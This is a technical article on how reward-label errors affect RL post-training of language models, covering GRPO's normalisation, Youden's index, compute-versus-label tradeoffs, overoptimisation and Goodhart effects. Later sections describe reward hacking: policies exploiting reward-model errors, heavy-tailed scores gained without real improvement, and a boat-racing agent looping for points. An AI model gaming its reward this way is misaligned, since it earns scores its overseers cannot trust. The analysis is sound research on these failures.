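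Success is rarer on longer tasks. *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (2026) proves that if $n$ steps must all succeed, each with probability $p$, the signal-to-noise ratio is roughly proportional to $p^{n/2}$. The number of rollouts needed grows as the inverse square of that ratio. If each step succeeds 90% of the time, a 100-step task needs about 4,600 times as many rollouts as a 20-step task.

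Han and Yang studied the other extreme, a policy close to the best one, using control problems such as pushing an object so that it stops at a target. Their policies draw each action from a bell curve, and training adjusts both its centre and width. The rewards contained no errors, so all the noise came from sampling.

For the simplest of these problems, once the bell curve is narrow, halving its width quadruples the noise-to-signal ratio. The best policy has no randomness, so the ratio grows without limit as training approaches it. In a 30-step version of the object-pushing task, training with the exact gradient converged smoothly, while training on sampled rollouts was stable at first and then oscillated near the optimum.

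In another problem, one inaccurate update near the optimum made the bell curve narrower, which raised the noise further until the policy collapsed. A larger batch of rollouts delayed the collapse, and the exact gradient prevented it. Han and Yang note that a perfect baseline can stop the noise from growing in the simple problems, but a baseline whose error does not shrink may not. Label error should have the same effect as that baseline error, since it does not shrink as the policy improves.

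These results may overstate the danger of sudden collapse in language models, which choose from a fixed list of tokens. In the two-action example, the variance from label error shrinks as the policy becomes nearly deterministic, but the squared gradient shrinks faster. This suggests that the updates become small and mostly noise. Adam, a common training algorithm that rescales updates by their recent size, can make them large again.

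### Why dividing by the standard deviation introduces bias

Random reward error averages out in the numerator of GRPO's advantage but not in the denominator, because it increases the labels' standard deviation on average. A larger standard deviation shrinks every advantage.

The simplest example is a group of two rollouts. After GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, the rollout with the higher label gets +1 and the other gets −1, however small the difference between the labels. Suppose two answers have true rewards of 1 and 0, and each label has normally distributed error with variance 1. The better answer gets the higher label 76% of the time, so its average advantage is 0.76 − 0.24 = 0.52, compared with 1 for exact labels. Without the division, its average advantage is 0.5 with or without error. Two equally good answers should both get zero, but GRPO gives one +1 and the other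 −1 at random.

Some bias exists even with exact labels. *SocialRL* (2026) proves that GRPO's average update follows the policy gradient, rescaled by the standard deviation, with a correction proportional to $1/G$. One cause is that the standard deviation of a small sample tends to be too low. A formula in *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (2026) gives a shortfall of about 3.5% for eight normally distributed rewards.

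Larger groups remove that correction, but label error still affects the denominator. For flipped right-or-wrong labels, El Mansouri and colleagues show that the expected Dr. GRPO gradient is multiplied by one minus the sum of the two error rates. GRPO's gradient is also multiplied by the ratio of the true standard deviation to the noisy one. The table uses their formula to calculate how much of the error-free update remains with a 10% error rate in each direction.

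| Pass rate on the prompt | Dr. GRPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 10% or 90% | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| 1% or 99% | 0.80 | 0.26 |

If label error scaled every prompt's gradient by the same factor of 0.80, a larger step size could compensate. Under GRPO the shrinkage differs between prompts, so label error changes how much each prompt counts and therefore the direction of the combined update. This is a bias relative to GRPO with exact labels, but it is not necessarily harmful. GRPO gives extra weight to prompts that the policy almost always or almost never solves, and label error removes part of this weighting, which Dr. GRPO deliberately drops.

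A wrong label changes every advantage in its group, and on a graded scale the change can be large. Suppose four answers deserve 10, 0, 0 and 10 points, and a grader types 100 for the first. Their advantages become +1.72, −0.65, −0.65 and −0.42. The update now lowers the probability of the second right answer, whose advantage is only 0.24 above those of the wrong answers, down from 2. *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation* (2026) shows that such differences vanish as the one error grows. Dividing by the group's standard deviation does keep the mistaken label from dominating the update, since without it the first answer's advantage would be 72.5.

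Random reward error does the most damage in groups whose answers are all right or all wrong, which should give no update. *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the probability that a group of $G$ answers is mixed, with some right and some wrong, as $1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$ for a pass rate $p$. At a pass rate of 99%, only 7.7% of groups of eight are mixed. If 10% of labels are flipped in each direction, 60% of groups appear mixed, and most of those contain eight right answers.

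*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that with right-or-wrong labels, GRPO's update for a prompt is the difference between the average log-probability gradients of accepted and rejected rollouts, multiplied by the group's standard deviation. When one label in a group of eight differs from the rest, the multiplier is 0.33, about two thirds of the 0.5 for an even split. Dr. GRPO multiplies by the variance instead, so the same group's multiplier is only 44% of the one for an even split. If the differing label is a random mistake, the resulting updates average out over many groups but add noise in the meantime, and GRPO gives them more weight than Dr. GRPO does.

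Label error also makes the spread of rewards a less reliable sign that a prompt is worth learning from. In *RAGEN-2*, Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) trained agents only on the prompts with the widest spread. In FrozenLake, a game about crossing a slippery grid, this beat ordinary training when the randomness of the agent's moves was 50% or lower. The advantage disappeared at 80% and above, because much of the spread then came from chance. The randomness was in the game and the labels were exact, but random label error would also widen the spread without making a prompt more useful for training.

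## Does noise only slow learning, or does it lower the final result?

Random label errors make updates smaller on average and noisier. If that is their only effect, a developer with noisy labels can train for longer and end up with the same model. But if the errors also lower the accuracy at which training settles, the developer needs better labels, because more training won't recover the lost accuracy.

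Two ICML 2026 papers appear to disagree about whether noise lowers the final result. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) argues that noise changes the speed of learning but not the final result, as long as the labels are better than chance. El Mansouri and colleagues prove that noisy labels lead to a strictly worse final policy. Both papers study right-or-wrong rewards with random errors at fixed rates.

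### Youden's index and the advantage gap

Let $\rho_+$ be the verifier's false positive rate and $\rho_-$ its false negative rate. Youden's index is

$$J = 1 - \rho_+ - \rho_-$$

$J$ is the probability that a right answer earns a reward, $1-\rho_-$, minus the probability that a wrong one does, $\rho_+$. It is unrelated to the expected reward $J(\theta)$. A perfect verifier has $J = 1$. A coin flip has $J = 0$, and so does a verifier that accepts everything. A negative $J$ means that wrong answers earn rewards more often than right ones. For the two checkers that Gupta and Joshi compared on competition problems, the reported error rates give a $J$ of about 0.90 for the rule-based checker and 0.50 for the AI verifier.

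The index determines how strongly GRPO separates right answers from wrong ones. Suppose a share $u$ of the policy's answers to a prompt are wrong. The average label is then

$$\mu = (1-\rho_-)(1-u) + \rho_+ u = (1-\rho_-) - Ju$$

and the standard deviation of the labels is $\sigma = \sqrt{\mu(1-\mu)}$. In a large group, GRPO's average advantages are

$$\text{right: } \frac{(1-\rho_-)-\mu}{\sigma} = \frac{Ju}{\sigma}, \qquad \text{wrong: } \frac{\rho_+-\mu}{\sigma} = -\frac{J(1-u)}{\sigma}$$

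The gap between the average advantages of right and wrong answers is $J/\sigma$. If half the answers are right and labels flip 20% of the time in each direction, then $J = 0.6$ and $\sigma = 0.5$. Right answers get an average advantage of +0.6 and wrong ones −0.6, a gap of 1.2. With correct labels, the advantages would be +1 and −1, a gap of 2.

### The argument that noise only slows learning

Rad and colleagues turn this gap into an equation for the share of wrong answers. In the simplest version, a single parameter $z$ sets $u$ through the logistic function. One training step with step size $\eta$ changes $z$ by $-\eta\, u(1-u)\, J/\sigma$ on average. The factor $u(1-u)$ is the gradient from the two-action example. A small change in $z$ then changes $u$ by $u(1-u)$ times as much. Multiplying the two gives

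$$\frac{du}{dt} = -\eta\, \frac{J}{\sigma(u)}\, u^2 (1-u)^2$$

where $t$ counts training steps. Everything on the right is positive except the minus sign and possibly $J$, so the sign of $J$ decides the direction of learning:

- If $J > 0$, the share of wrong answers falls toward zero.
- If $J = 0$, it has no tendency to move either way.
- If $J < 0$, it rises toward one, and training destroys whatever ability the policy had.

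The first case is the basis for the claim that noise slows learning without changing the final result. A verifier with $J = 0.3$ and a perfect one both lead to a policy that is always right, but training takes longer with the noisy verifier. However, if the policy never answers a prompt correctly, training has no right answer to reinforce, and $u$ stays at 1.

The equation also shows how much longer training takes with false negatives. Without them, almost every label near the end of training is a 1, so the standard deviation approaches zero along with $u$. Dividing by this small number enlarges the updates, and the share of wrong answers falls as $1/t^2$. If there are any false negatives, the verifier keeps rejecting some right answers however good the policy becomes, so the standard deviation stays above zero. The updates are then no longer enlarged, and the share of wrong answers falls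 only as $1/t$.

The difference between the two is large. The table shows the equation's solution for a policy that starts with half its answers wrong, with time in units of $1/\eta$.

| Wrong answers remaining | Correct labels | 10% false positives only | 10% false negatives only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.3 | 5.7 | 6.6 |
| 1% | 20 | 21 | 41 |
| 0.1% | 63 | 67 | 346 |

Rad and colleagues suggest that training time grows roughly as $1/J$, so a verifier with $J = 0.5$ would need about twice as many steps. Both noisy columns have $J = 0.9$, for which the rule predicts 11% more steps. That estimate is about right for the false positives but far too low for the false negatives, which multiply the time to reach 0.1% by more than five.

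A fuller version of the model includes several correct methods and several kinds of mistake. The sign of $J$ still determines whether correct answers take over. With a useful verifier, the policy gradually concentrates on the correct method it used most often at the start. The remaining wrong answers spread evenly over the kinds of mistake, which slows their decline somewhat. Clipping makes no difference in the model as long as the steps are small.

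The equation describes the policy's average movement, assuming very large groups and very small steps. It leaves out the randomness of real updates, which can outweigh the average movement once the policy is nearly always right. The equation is therefore least reliable late in training, where its most distinctive prediction applies.

### A test on code generation

To test the prediction about the sign of $J$, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model from Alibaba, on 10,239 Python problems. They treated the unit tests as correct and flipped their results at chosen rates. They ran each setting five times, for 1,410 steps per run, with eight rollouts per prompt and no KL penalty. The accuracies below are averages on 594 separate problems. Before this training, the model solved about 12.8% of them.

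| Youden's index | False positive rate | False negative rate | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

As predicted, accuracy rose in every setting with a positive $J$, barely changed when $J$ was zero, and collapsed when $J$ was negative. The model still learned something when the verifier rejected 70% of its correct programs.

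But the collapse was much faster than the equation implies. A $J$ of −0.1 is a weaker signal than a $J$ of 0.3, yet it wiped out nearly all of the model's accuracy in the time the stronger signal took to add two or three points. Rad and colleagues suggest, as a partial explanation, that the model may have written longer answers as it got worse. The software gave zero reward to any answer over the length limit, so longer answers would add false negatives and lower $J$ further.

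The two rows with $J = 0.3$ differ by 1.4 points, in favour of the verifier that made only false negatives. Rad and colleagues link this to their result about late decay, but that result favours the other verifier, since decay is faster when there are no false negatives. The standard deviation in the equation explains the gap better. When a policy is right only 13% of the time and the verifier also rejects most right answers, nearly every label is 0, the standard deviation is about 0.19, and GRPO scales up the few successes. With 70% false positives, the labels are a mix of 1s and 0s, and the standard deviation is about 0.44. The average update is therefore about 2.3 times as large with the false negatives as with the false positives.

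When the policy's accuracy is 50%, false positives and false negatives slow learning equally, and above 50% false negatives slow it more. So neither kind of error is worse in general, even in this simple model. False positives are the greater concern when training on problems the policy usually fails, and false negatives are when further training a policy that usually succeeds.

### The argument that noise lowers the final result

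El Mansouri and colleagues start from a version of GRPO with a KL penalty of weight $\beta$. They build on *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Mroueh, 2025), which analysed the same process with correct labels.

Training proceeds in rounds. In each round, the algorithm computes advantages from the current policy and then finds the policy with the best balance between expected advantage and KL penalty. That policy has a simple form: take the starting policy's probability for each answer, multiply it by $e^{A/\beta}$, where $A$ is the answer's average advantage, and rescale so that the probabilities sum to one. Every right answer has the same average advantage and so does every wrong one, so only the gap between them affects the pass rate $p$. In terms of odds,

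$$\frac{p_k}{1-p_k} = \frac{p_{\text{ref}}}{1-p_{\text{ref}}}\, \exp\!\left(\frac{1}{\beta}\cdot\frac{J}{\sigma(p_{k-1})}\right)$$

where $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting pass rate and $p_k$ is the pass rate after round $k$. The exponent contains the same $J/\sigma$ as before. The published version also has the usual small constant, or stabiliser, under the square root in $\sigma$.

Suppose the policy starts at a pass rate of 0.2, so its odds are 0.25, and let $\beta = 1$ with no stabiliser. With correct labels, $\sigma$ is 0.4 and the gap is 2.5. The odds become $0.25 \times e^{2.5} = 3.05$, which is a pass rate of 0.75. The gap is smaller at this pass rate, so the next rounds give 0.72, 0.70 and 0.69, before settling at a fixed point of about 0.68.

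Now let both error rates be 0.2. The first gap is only $0.6/0.466 = 1.29$, which raises the odds to 0.90 and the pass rate to 0.475. The next round gives 0.454, and further rounds leave it there. Noise has lowered the final pass rate from about 0.68 to about 0.45.

By the theorem, something like this happens at any nonzero error rates, as long as $J$ is positive. The variance of noisy labels equals $J^2 p(1-p)$ plus a positive amount from the flips, so $J/\sigma$ is always smaller than with correct labels, and each round raises the odds by less. El Mansouri and colleagues also prove that the noisy policy ends up better than the starting one.

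Their statement that the noisy fixed point is lower needs qualification, because Mroueh shows that there can be several fixed points. In the example above, correct labels have a second fixed point at a pass rate of 1, though the sequence does not reach it from 0.2. Their statement does hold if we compare the lowest fixed points with and without noise, or the highest ones.

### The penalty explains most of the disagreement

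In this example, the KL penalty stops the policy from improving further. Each round starts again from the original odds and multiplies them by a limited factor, which noise makes smaller. Lowering the penalty weight $\beta$ increases the effect of the same gap. Since the standard deviation of a right-or-wrong label is at most one half, the gap is at least $2J$, and the odds are multiplied by at least $e^{2J/\beta}$. That factor grows without limit as $\beta$ approaches zero, so the final pass rate approaches 1 for any positive $J$. The table continues the example, again from a starting pass rate of 0.2.

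| Penalty weight | Final pass rate, correct labels | Final pass rate, 20% errors each way |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.45 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| 0.1 | 1.00 | Above 0.9999 |

Rad and colleagues reach much the same conclusion when they add a penalty to their own equation. The second term is the penalty's pull toward the starting policy:

$$\frac{du}{dt} = -\eta\, \frac{J}{\sigma(u)}\, u^2(1-u)^2 \;-\; \beta\, u(1-u)\left(\log\frac{u}{1-u} - \log\frac{u_{\text{ref}}}{1-u_{\text{ref}}}\right)$$

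Training now settles where the effect of the rewards balances that of the penalty. If $J$ is positive, the policy ends with fewer wrong answers than it started with, but some remain. Noise leaves more of them by weakening the effect of the rewards, and their share shrinks to zero as $\beta$ does. At $J = 0$ the policy returns to its starting accuracy. When $J$ is negative, the penalty prevents a total collapse. So the claim that noise affects only the speed of learning applies to training without a penalty, and Rad and colleagues set the penalty to zero in the code experiment.

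Gupta and Joshi reconcile the two papers in a similar way. They add that El Mansouri and colleagues trained without clipping and for a fixed number of passes through the data, and both choices probably contributed to the losses in that paper's experiments.

The penalty can hardly have caused those losses. El Mansouri and colleagues used a penalty weight of 0.01, and their noisy runs finished up to 31 points below the runs with correct labels. Even in the worst case, where $J$ was 0.1, the recursion multiplies the starting odds by at least $e^{20}$, or about 485 million, which puts the final pass rate very close to 1 on any problem that the model sometimes solves. The runs ended far below that, so they cannot have reached the fixed point that the theorem describes, perhaps because they were too short.

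Mroueh's experiment supports this reading. With correct labels and a penalty weight of 0.1, one pass through the training data raised a small Qwen model's test accuracy from 21% to 37.5%. The recursion, however, predicts nearly 100% on every question the model could sometimes answer at the start. It assumes each round finds the best possible policy, while real training takes a limited number of gradient steps and shares one set of parameters among thousands of problems.

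The theorem therefore matters most when the penalty is heavy, and it doesn't matter for the many reasoning models trained without a penalty. When a lightly penalised run with noisy labels ends with a worse result than one with clean labels, slow learning is the more likely cause.

### Can more rollouts make up for worse labels?

Mitsuhashi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR*, tested whether extra computation closes the gap in practice. They trained two Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. They varied the false positive rate and the false negative rate over six values each, from 0% to 50%, and ran each of the 36 combinations with 8, 16 and 32 rollouts per prompt, for a total of 108 runs per model.

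More rollouts helped at every level of noise, but with diminishing returns, and the noisy runs remained less accurate than the clean ones. According to a smooth surface fitted to the results, each doubling of the rollouts adds about 3.4 points of accuracy for the larger model, so going from 8 to 32 adds about 7. Raising both error rates from 0% to 40% lowers accuracy by about 18 points, and raising them to 50% lowers it by 42. At 50% no number of rollouts could help, because $J$ is zero and the labels contain no information about correctness.

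An appendix to the same paper reports results more favourable to extra computation. Mitsuhashi and colleagues widened the range to between 4 and 64 rollouts, with equal error rates in both directions. The larger model did better with 30% errors and 64 rollouts than with correct labels and 4 rollouts, and the smaller model did so even with 40% errors. They acknowledge that in many cases the extra computation eventually makes up for the errors. However, the noisy runs needed 16 times as many rollouts, and a clean run with 64 rollouts would usually do better still.

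They also conclude that false negatives hurt more than false positives, the opposite of what Rad and colleagues found at $J = 0.3$. Their evidence is weak. In the surface fitted to the larger model's final accuracy, a 50% false negative rate alone lowers accuracy only about 2 points more than a 50% false positive rate alone. In the smaller model's surface, false positives do more damage, lowering accuracy by 14 points compared with 10 for false negatives.

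This reversal is roughly what Rad and colleagues' equation predicts. False negatives should slow learning more when accuracy is above 50%, and false positives should slow it more when accuracy is below 50%. The larger model finished above 50% when trained with correct labels, and the smaller one spent most of its training below 50%. But each setting was run only once, so differences of this size could be due to chance.

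For the larger model, the fitted surface predicts accuracy about 8 points higher with 30% false positives than with correct labels. Mitsuhashi and colleagues suggest that a moderate number of false positives may act as a useful disturbance during training, but they warn that this result needs careful interpretation. The same formula also predicts a gain of about the same size from 27% false negatives, which conflicts with their statement that false negatives do steady harm. The predicted gains more likely come from fitting a quadratic curve. If accuracy barely changes at low error rates and then drops steeply, a quadratic curve can match the drop only by rising first.

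### Why a finite run cannot settle the question

In that study, the team ran each setting once, with one random seed and one pass through the data. They stopped after one pass because the training reward had levelled off well before the end. But a noisy reward doesn't reliably show whether learning has stopped. With 30% errors in each direction, $J$ is 0.4, so a five-point rise in true accuracy raises the average label by only two points. A curve that falls as $1/t$ also looks flat long before it reaches its limit.

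The experiment varied the number of rollouts per prompt (the group size), not the number of training steps. In Rad and colleagues' equation, time means training steps, and group size does not appear. Larger groups make each update less random but do not make the average update larger. A noisy run with more rollouts and the same number of steps should therefore stay behind.

The claim that noise leaves the outcome unchanged means that, for any target accuracy below 100%, a noisy run with positive $J$ will eventually pass the target. A finite run can neither refute nor confirm this. A run that ended below the target might have reached it later, and Rad and colleagues say that their 1,410 steps leave the final accuracy open. All three teams also measured accuracy on problems outside the training set, where a model can stop improving for reasons unrelated to the labels.

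A more informative test would be to continue noisy runs without a penalty for many times longer than the clean ones, with several seeds, and see whether the gap keeps shrinking. None of the three teams did this.

The difference between slower learning and a worse final result matters less to a developer with a fixed budget than it does in theory. In the earlier example with 10% false negatives, if a run with correct labels were long enough to reduce wrong answers to 0.1%, a run of the same length with noisy labels would leave about 0.6%. Getting the noisy run to 0.1% would take more than five times as many steps, and the developer would have to pay to label all the additional rollouts.

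## Which reward errors average out, and which does the policy learn?

Labelling more rollouts reduces random error. But Timor and colleagues prove that a systematic error, such as a bonus for a confident tone, changes the average update no matter how many rollouts are labelled.

### A biased label adds its own gradient

Suppose every label equals the true reward plus a bias $b(y)$ that depends on the output. The policy-gradient estimate $\tilde g$ is then ordinary REINFORCE for a different task, in which the reward is $r + b$. The expected reward in that task is the true expected reward $J(\theta)$ plus the expected bias $B(\theta)$, so

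$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde g] = \nabla J(\theta) + \nabla B(\theta)$$

The average squared distance between the estimate and the true gradient has two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde g - \nabla J\|^2 = \frac{1}{K}\operatorname{Var}[\tilde g^{(1)}] + \|\nabla B\|^2$$

where $\tilde g^{(1)}$ is the estimate from a single rollout. To derive this, write the distance as the estimate's deviation from its own average plus the fixed offset $\nabla B$. The deviation averages zero, so the cross term vanishes. The number of rollouts $K$ divides only the first part.

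In the earlier two-action example, A is worth 1, B is worth 0, and the true gradient is 0.25 when both are equally likely. Suppose a grader adds 0.5 to every B, and each label also has random error with variance 1. With the average label as the baseline and $K$ rollouts, the random error contributes $0.25/K$ to the squared distance between the estimated and true gradients. The bias halves the average gradient to 0.125, which contributes 0.0156 whatever $K$ is. The two contributions are equal at 16 rollouts, but at 1,600 the bias accounts for 99% of the squared distance, and more rollouts would barely reduce it.

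Here the bias only slows learning, because A still gets the higher label. A bonus of 1.5 would give B the higher label, and the policy would learn to choose the wrong action.

The log-probability gradient averages to zero, so $\nabla B$ equals its covariance with the bias. A grader who scores every answer one point too high therefore adds nothing to $\nabla B$. A bias does damage when it correlates with something the policy can do more or less often, such as writing long answers. Misprints scattered through an answer key have little in common, so their effects on the shared parameters partly cancel over many prompts.

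### How random errors become fixed

A reward model repeats its errors even when they come from annotators' random mistakes, so the policy can learn to exploit them.

Suppose ten styles of answer are equally good, and annotators label each style four times, with a random error variance of 1 per label. A reward model that learns the average label for each style will typically be off by 0.5. The highest-scoring style will, on average, score 0.77 above its true quality. A policy that moves to this style raises its modeled reward by 0.77 without improving its answers. With a hundred styles, the illusory gain is 1.25.

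Extra rollouts don't reduce the illusory gain and may increase it, because they make the policy more likely to settle on the overrated style. Training the reward model on sixteen labels per style instead of four would halve the illusory gain.

### How much of an apparent gain is real?

When the styles also differ in true quality, part of the gain is real. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for the simplest case. Let $X$ be an output's true quality and $Z$ the reward model's error, so that the score is $U = X + Z$. Assume that $X$ and $Z$ are independent and normally distributed, with variances $\sigma_X^2$ and $\sigma_Z^2$, and measure both from their averages. Then

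$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid U = u] = \lambda u, \qquad \lambda = \frac{\sigma_X^2}{\sigma_X^2 + \sigma_Z^2}$$

The remainder $X - \lambda U$ has covariance $\sigma_X^2 - \lambda(\sigma_X^2 + \sigma_Z^2) = 0$ with the score $U$. For jointly normal variables, zero covariance implies independence, so the remainder has mean zero at every score. The expected true quality at score $u$ is therefore $\lambda u$. If a policy favours outputs only because of their scores, its expected true gain is $\lambda$ times its apparent gain.

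If true quality and reward error have equal variances, half the apparent gain from picking the highest-scoring output is real on average. For example, if both variances are 1, the highest-scoring of 16 outputs has an average score 2.50 above the mean and an average true quality 1.25 above the mean.

With error-free scores, the selected output would have been 1.77 above the mean, so the errors reduced the gain by 29%, less than the 50% that the factor of one half suggests. In general, the policy achieves a fraction $\sqrt{\lambda}$ of the gain it would get from exact scores. Cutting the error variance to a quarter raises that fraction from 0.71 to 0.89.

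In this model, a higher score always means higher expected quality, so further optimisation never does harm. This conclusion depends on both assumptions, and either can fail.

### When a few errors are enormous

Normally distributed errors are almost never extreme. With a heavy-tailed distribution, the probability that an error exceeds $t$ falls more slowly than any exponential as $t$ grows, so extreme values are much more common. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that with heavy-tailed errors, a policy can score arbitrarily high with almost no KL divergence from its starting point and no real improvement. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

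Let $q(t)$ be the probability that the starting policy produces an output whose error exceeds $t$. A new policy produces such outputs with a small probability $\alpha$ and otherwise behaves as before. This raises the average score by about $\alpha t$ or more, at a cost in KL divergence of roughly

$$\alpha \log \frac{\alpha}{q(t)}$$

If $\alpha = c/t$, the score gain is at least $c$ for every $t$, and the KL divergence is at most about $(c/t)\log(1/q(t))$. With a heavy tail, $\log(1/q(t))$ grows more slowly than $t$, so the KL divergence approaches zero as $t$ grows. The table gives the KL divergence for $c = 10$ and three kinds of tail.

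| Size of error, $t$ | Share of such outputs | Heavy tail, $q = t^{-2}$ | Exponential tail, $q = e^{-t}$ | Normal tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 0.60 | 9.7 | 500 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.08 | 9.9 | 5,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.00015 | 10.0 | 5,000,000 |

In the bottom row, the heavy-tailed policy differs from the original on only one output in 100,000. Its average score is at least 10 points higher, but its average true quality can hardly have changed. A KL penalty for the change in policy would be very small.

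Light-tailed errors do much less harm. Kwa and colleagues prove that if these errors are independent of true quality, and true quality has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty raises the best policy's expected true quality without limit. They concede that the errors probably aren't independent of true quality in practice.

The two open reward models tested looked light-tailed. Scores from a 7-billion-parameter model on 16,000 generated texts were roughly normal. A search for high-scoring token sequences found one about 1.9 points above average, but the text was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would add 13.35 units of KL divergence and raise the average score by about 0.02. Both models date from 2023 or earlier, so the result may not apply to newer ones.

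The theorem also proves only that bad policies exist, and training may not find them. In the table's bottom row, the starting policy produces the extreme output once in a trillion attempts, and a policy gradient can't reinforce an output that it never samples. Bounded rewards, such as right-or-wrong labels, rule the problem out, and GRPO's advantages are bounded too.

### Reward-model overoptimisation

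Even without heavy tails, true quality can fall as a reward model's score rises, which researchers call overoptimisation. Gao and colleagues measured this in 2022, using a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human annotators. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the large model's comparisons, then optimised a policy against each one. The large model's score, which they treated as true quality, rose at first and later fell.

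The team used two methods: RL, and best-of-$n$ sampling, which generates $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The true gain $R$ followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants for each method. The first curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and the second at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. The researchers chose the first formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then predicted results up to $n = 60{,}000$.

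The labels in this experiment contained no random error, because the large model always marked the answer it scored higher as preferred. The decline must therefore come from mistakes the smaller reward models made in generalising from correct labels. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to the policy moving away from the text the reward model was trained on. For example, if longer answers were better throughout the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

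More labels reduced the problem. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were barely better than chance. Training on four times as many comparisons gave substantially better results, but four passes through the same comparisons were no better than one. A KL penalty had the same effect on the true score as stopping early, although the team warns that this finding may depend on the training settings.

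Another remedy is to collect new labels during training and refit the reward model to the policy's current outputs. If the constants stay the same and the distance $d$ is split evenly across $k$ rounds, the RL formula predicts an extra true gain of $\beta d \log k$. Refitting reduces the damage from unfamiliar text, but it does not recover the share that the Gaussian formula assigns to random error.

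Methods that skip the reward model have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for overoptimization in RL also fits methods that train the policy directly on preference pairs, using GPT-4's judgments as a proxy for true quality.

Gao and colleagues could not find a clean rule for how the true gain depends on the number of labels. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. For normally distributed true quality with standard deviation $\sigma$, they prove that the true gain is at most

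$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K_{\text{KL}},\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

Here $K_{\text{KL}}$ is the permitted KL divergence, $M$ is the number of comparisons, and $p$ is the fraction of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The second term arises because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers, and the best of $n$ normal draws is at most about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log n}$ above average. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million nearly doubles the logarithm, so if $p$ is close to 1, this bound rises by only about 38%.

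In their experiments, a 70-billion-parameter reward model labelled up to 300,000 comparisons, and models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters learned from those labels. The highest true gain grew roughly as $\sqrt{\log M}$, and this curve explained 97 to 99% of the variation in that gain. A plain logarithm fitted almost as well for the smallest model, so the evidence for diminishing returns is stronger than the evidence for the exact curve.

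The team repeated the test with random errors that changed 33.6% of the labels, drawn once and then kept fixed. The same curve explained about 95% of the variation, so random errors left the shape of the returns to extra labels largely unchanged.

The experiments picked or reweighted answers from a fixed policy and did not train a new one. The proof also assumes that the reward model is calibrated, meaning that each score equals the expected true quality given the labels. Optimising such a score cannot lower expected true quality, so the theory accounts for the ceiling on the gain but not the decline that Gao and colleagues observed.

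### What a learner cannot infer from its rewards

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies when a learner can identify false rewards and ignore them. In the paper's setting, every state has a true reward between 0 and 1, but the agent sees only the output of a corruption function, which may change that reward. In one example, an agent in a boat-racing game scored highly by circling a lagoon and hitting the same targets, while losing every race.

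An agent's regret is its shortfall in true reward compared with the best policy for the environment. If rewards can be corrupted in any way, no agent can have a worst-case regret below half that of the worst possible agent. The proof pairs each environment with another in which a true reward of $r$ becomes $1 - r$ and the corruption changes so that the agent sees the same rewards. The agent therefore behaves the same way in both. Its true rewards in the two environments add up to 1 per step, so doing better in one means doing worse in the other.

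That result isn't surprising, because unlimited corruption breaks any link between observed and true reward. A second theorem is more informative because it holds even when the agent can move freely, high rewards are common, and the agent knows that at most a few states are corrupt. In some environments that meet these conditions, a Bayesian agent that tries to maximise true reward still ends up permanently in one of the worst states. With 100 states that might be corrupt, its average regret per step can reach 0.99.

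The agent fails because it can learn about a state's reward only by visiting that state, where the corruption also occurs. Everitt and colleagues show that it can learn the true rewards if it can also observe them from other states. Each state's reward must be observable either from a state known to be safe or from more than $2q$ states, where $q$ is the largest possible number of corrupt states. With more than $2q$ states, most of the observations are always correct. If at most one state is corrupt, observations from three states are enough.

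For reward labels, this implies that a second opinion helps only if it doesn't have the same flaw as the first. Rerunning a program on new inputs provides that kind of check, unlike asking a panel of AI judges that share the same biases.

Everitt and colleagues also consider having the agent choose at random among high-reward states instead of always taking the highest. If two of 100 such states have false rewards, the agent picks one of those two 2% of the time, while an agent that maximizes reward might pick one every time. Choosing at random limits the damage without identifying the false rewards, but gives up some true reward when the highest score is genuine.

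### Systematic errors that help

Some systematic errors do no harm, and a few speed up learning. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, reached this conclusion by asking which outputs gain probability during training. In their main model, each output $y$ has its own adjustable score, called a logit, and a higher logit means a higher probability. Exact policy-gradient training changes the logit $z_y$ at the rate

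$$\frac{dz_y}{dt} = \pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - V\big)$$

where $V$ is the policy's current average reward. Because the rate depends on the output's probability, a common, mediocre output can grow much faster than a rare, excellent one.

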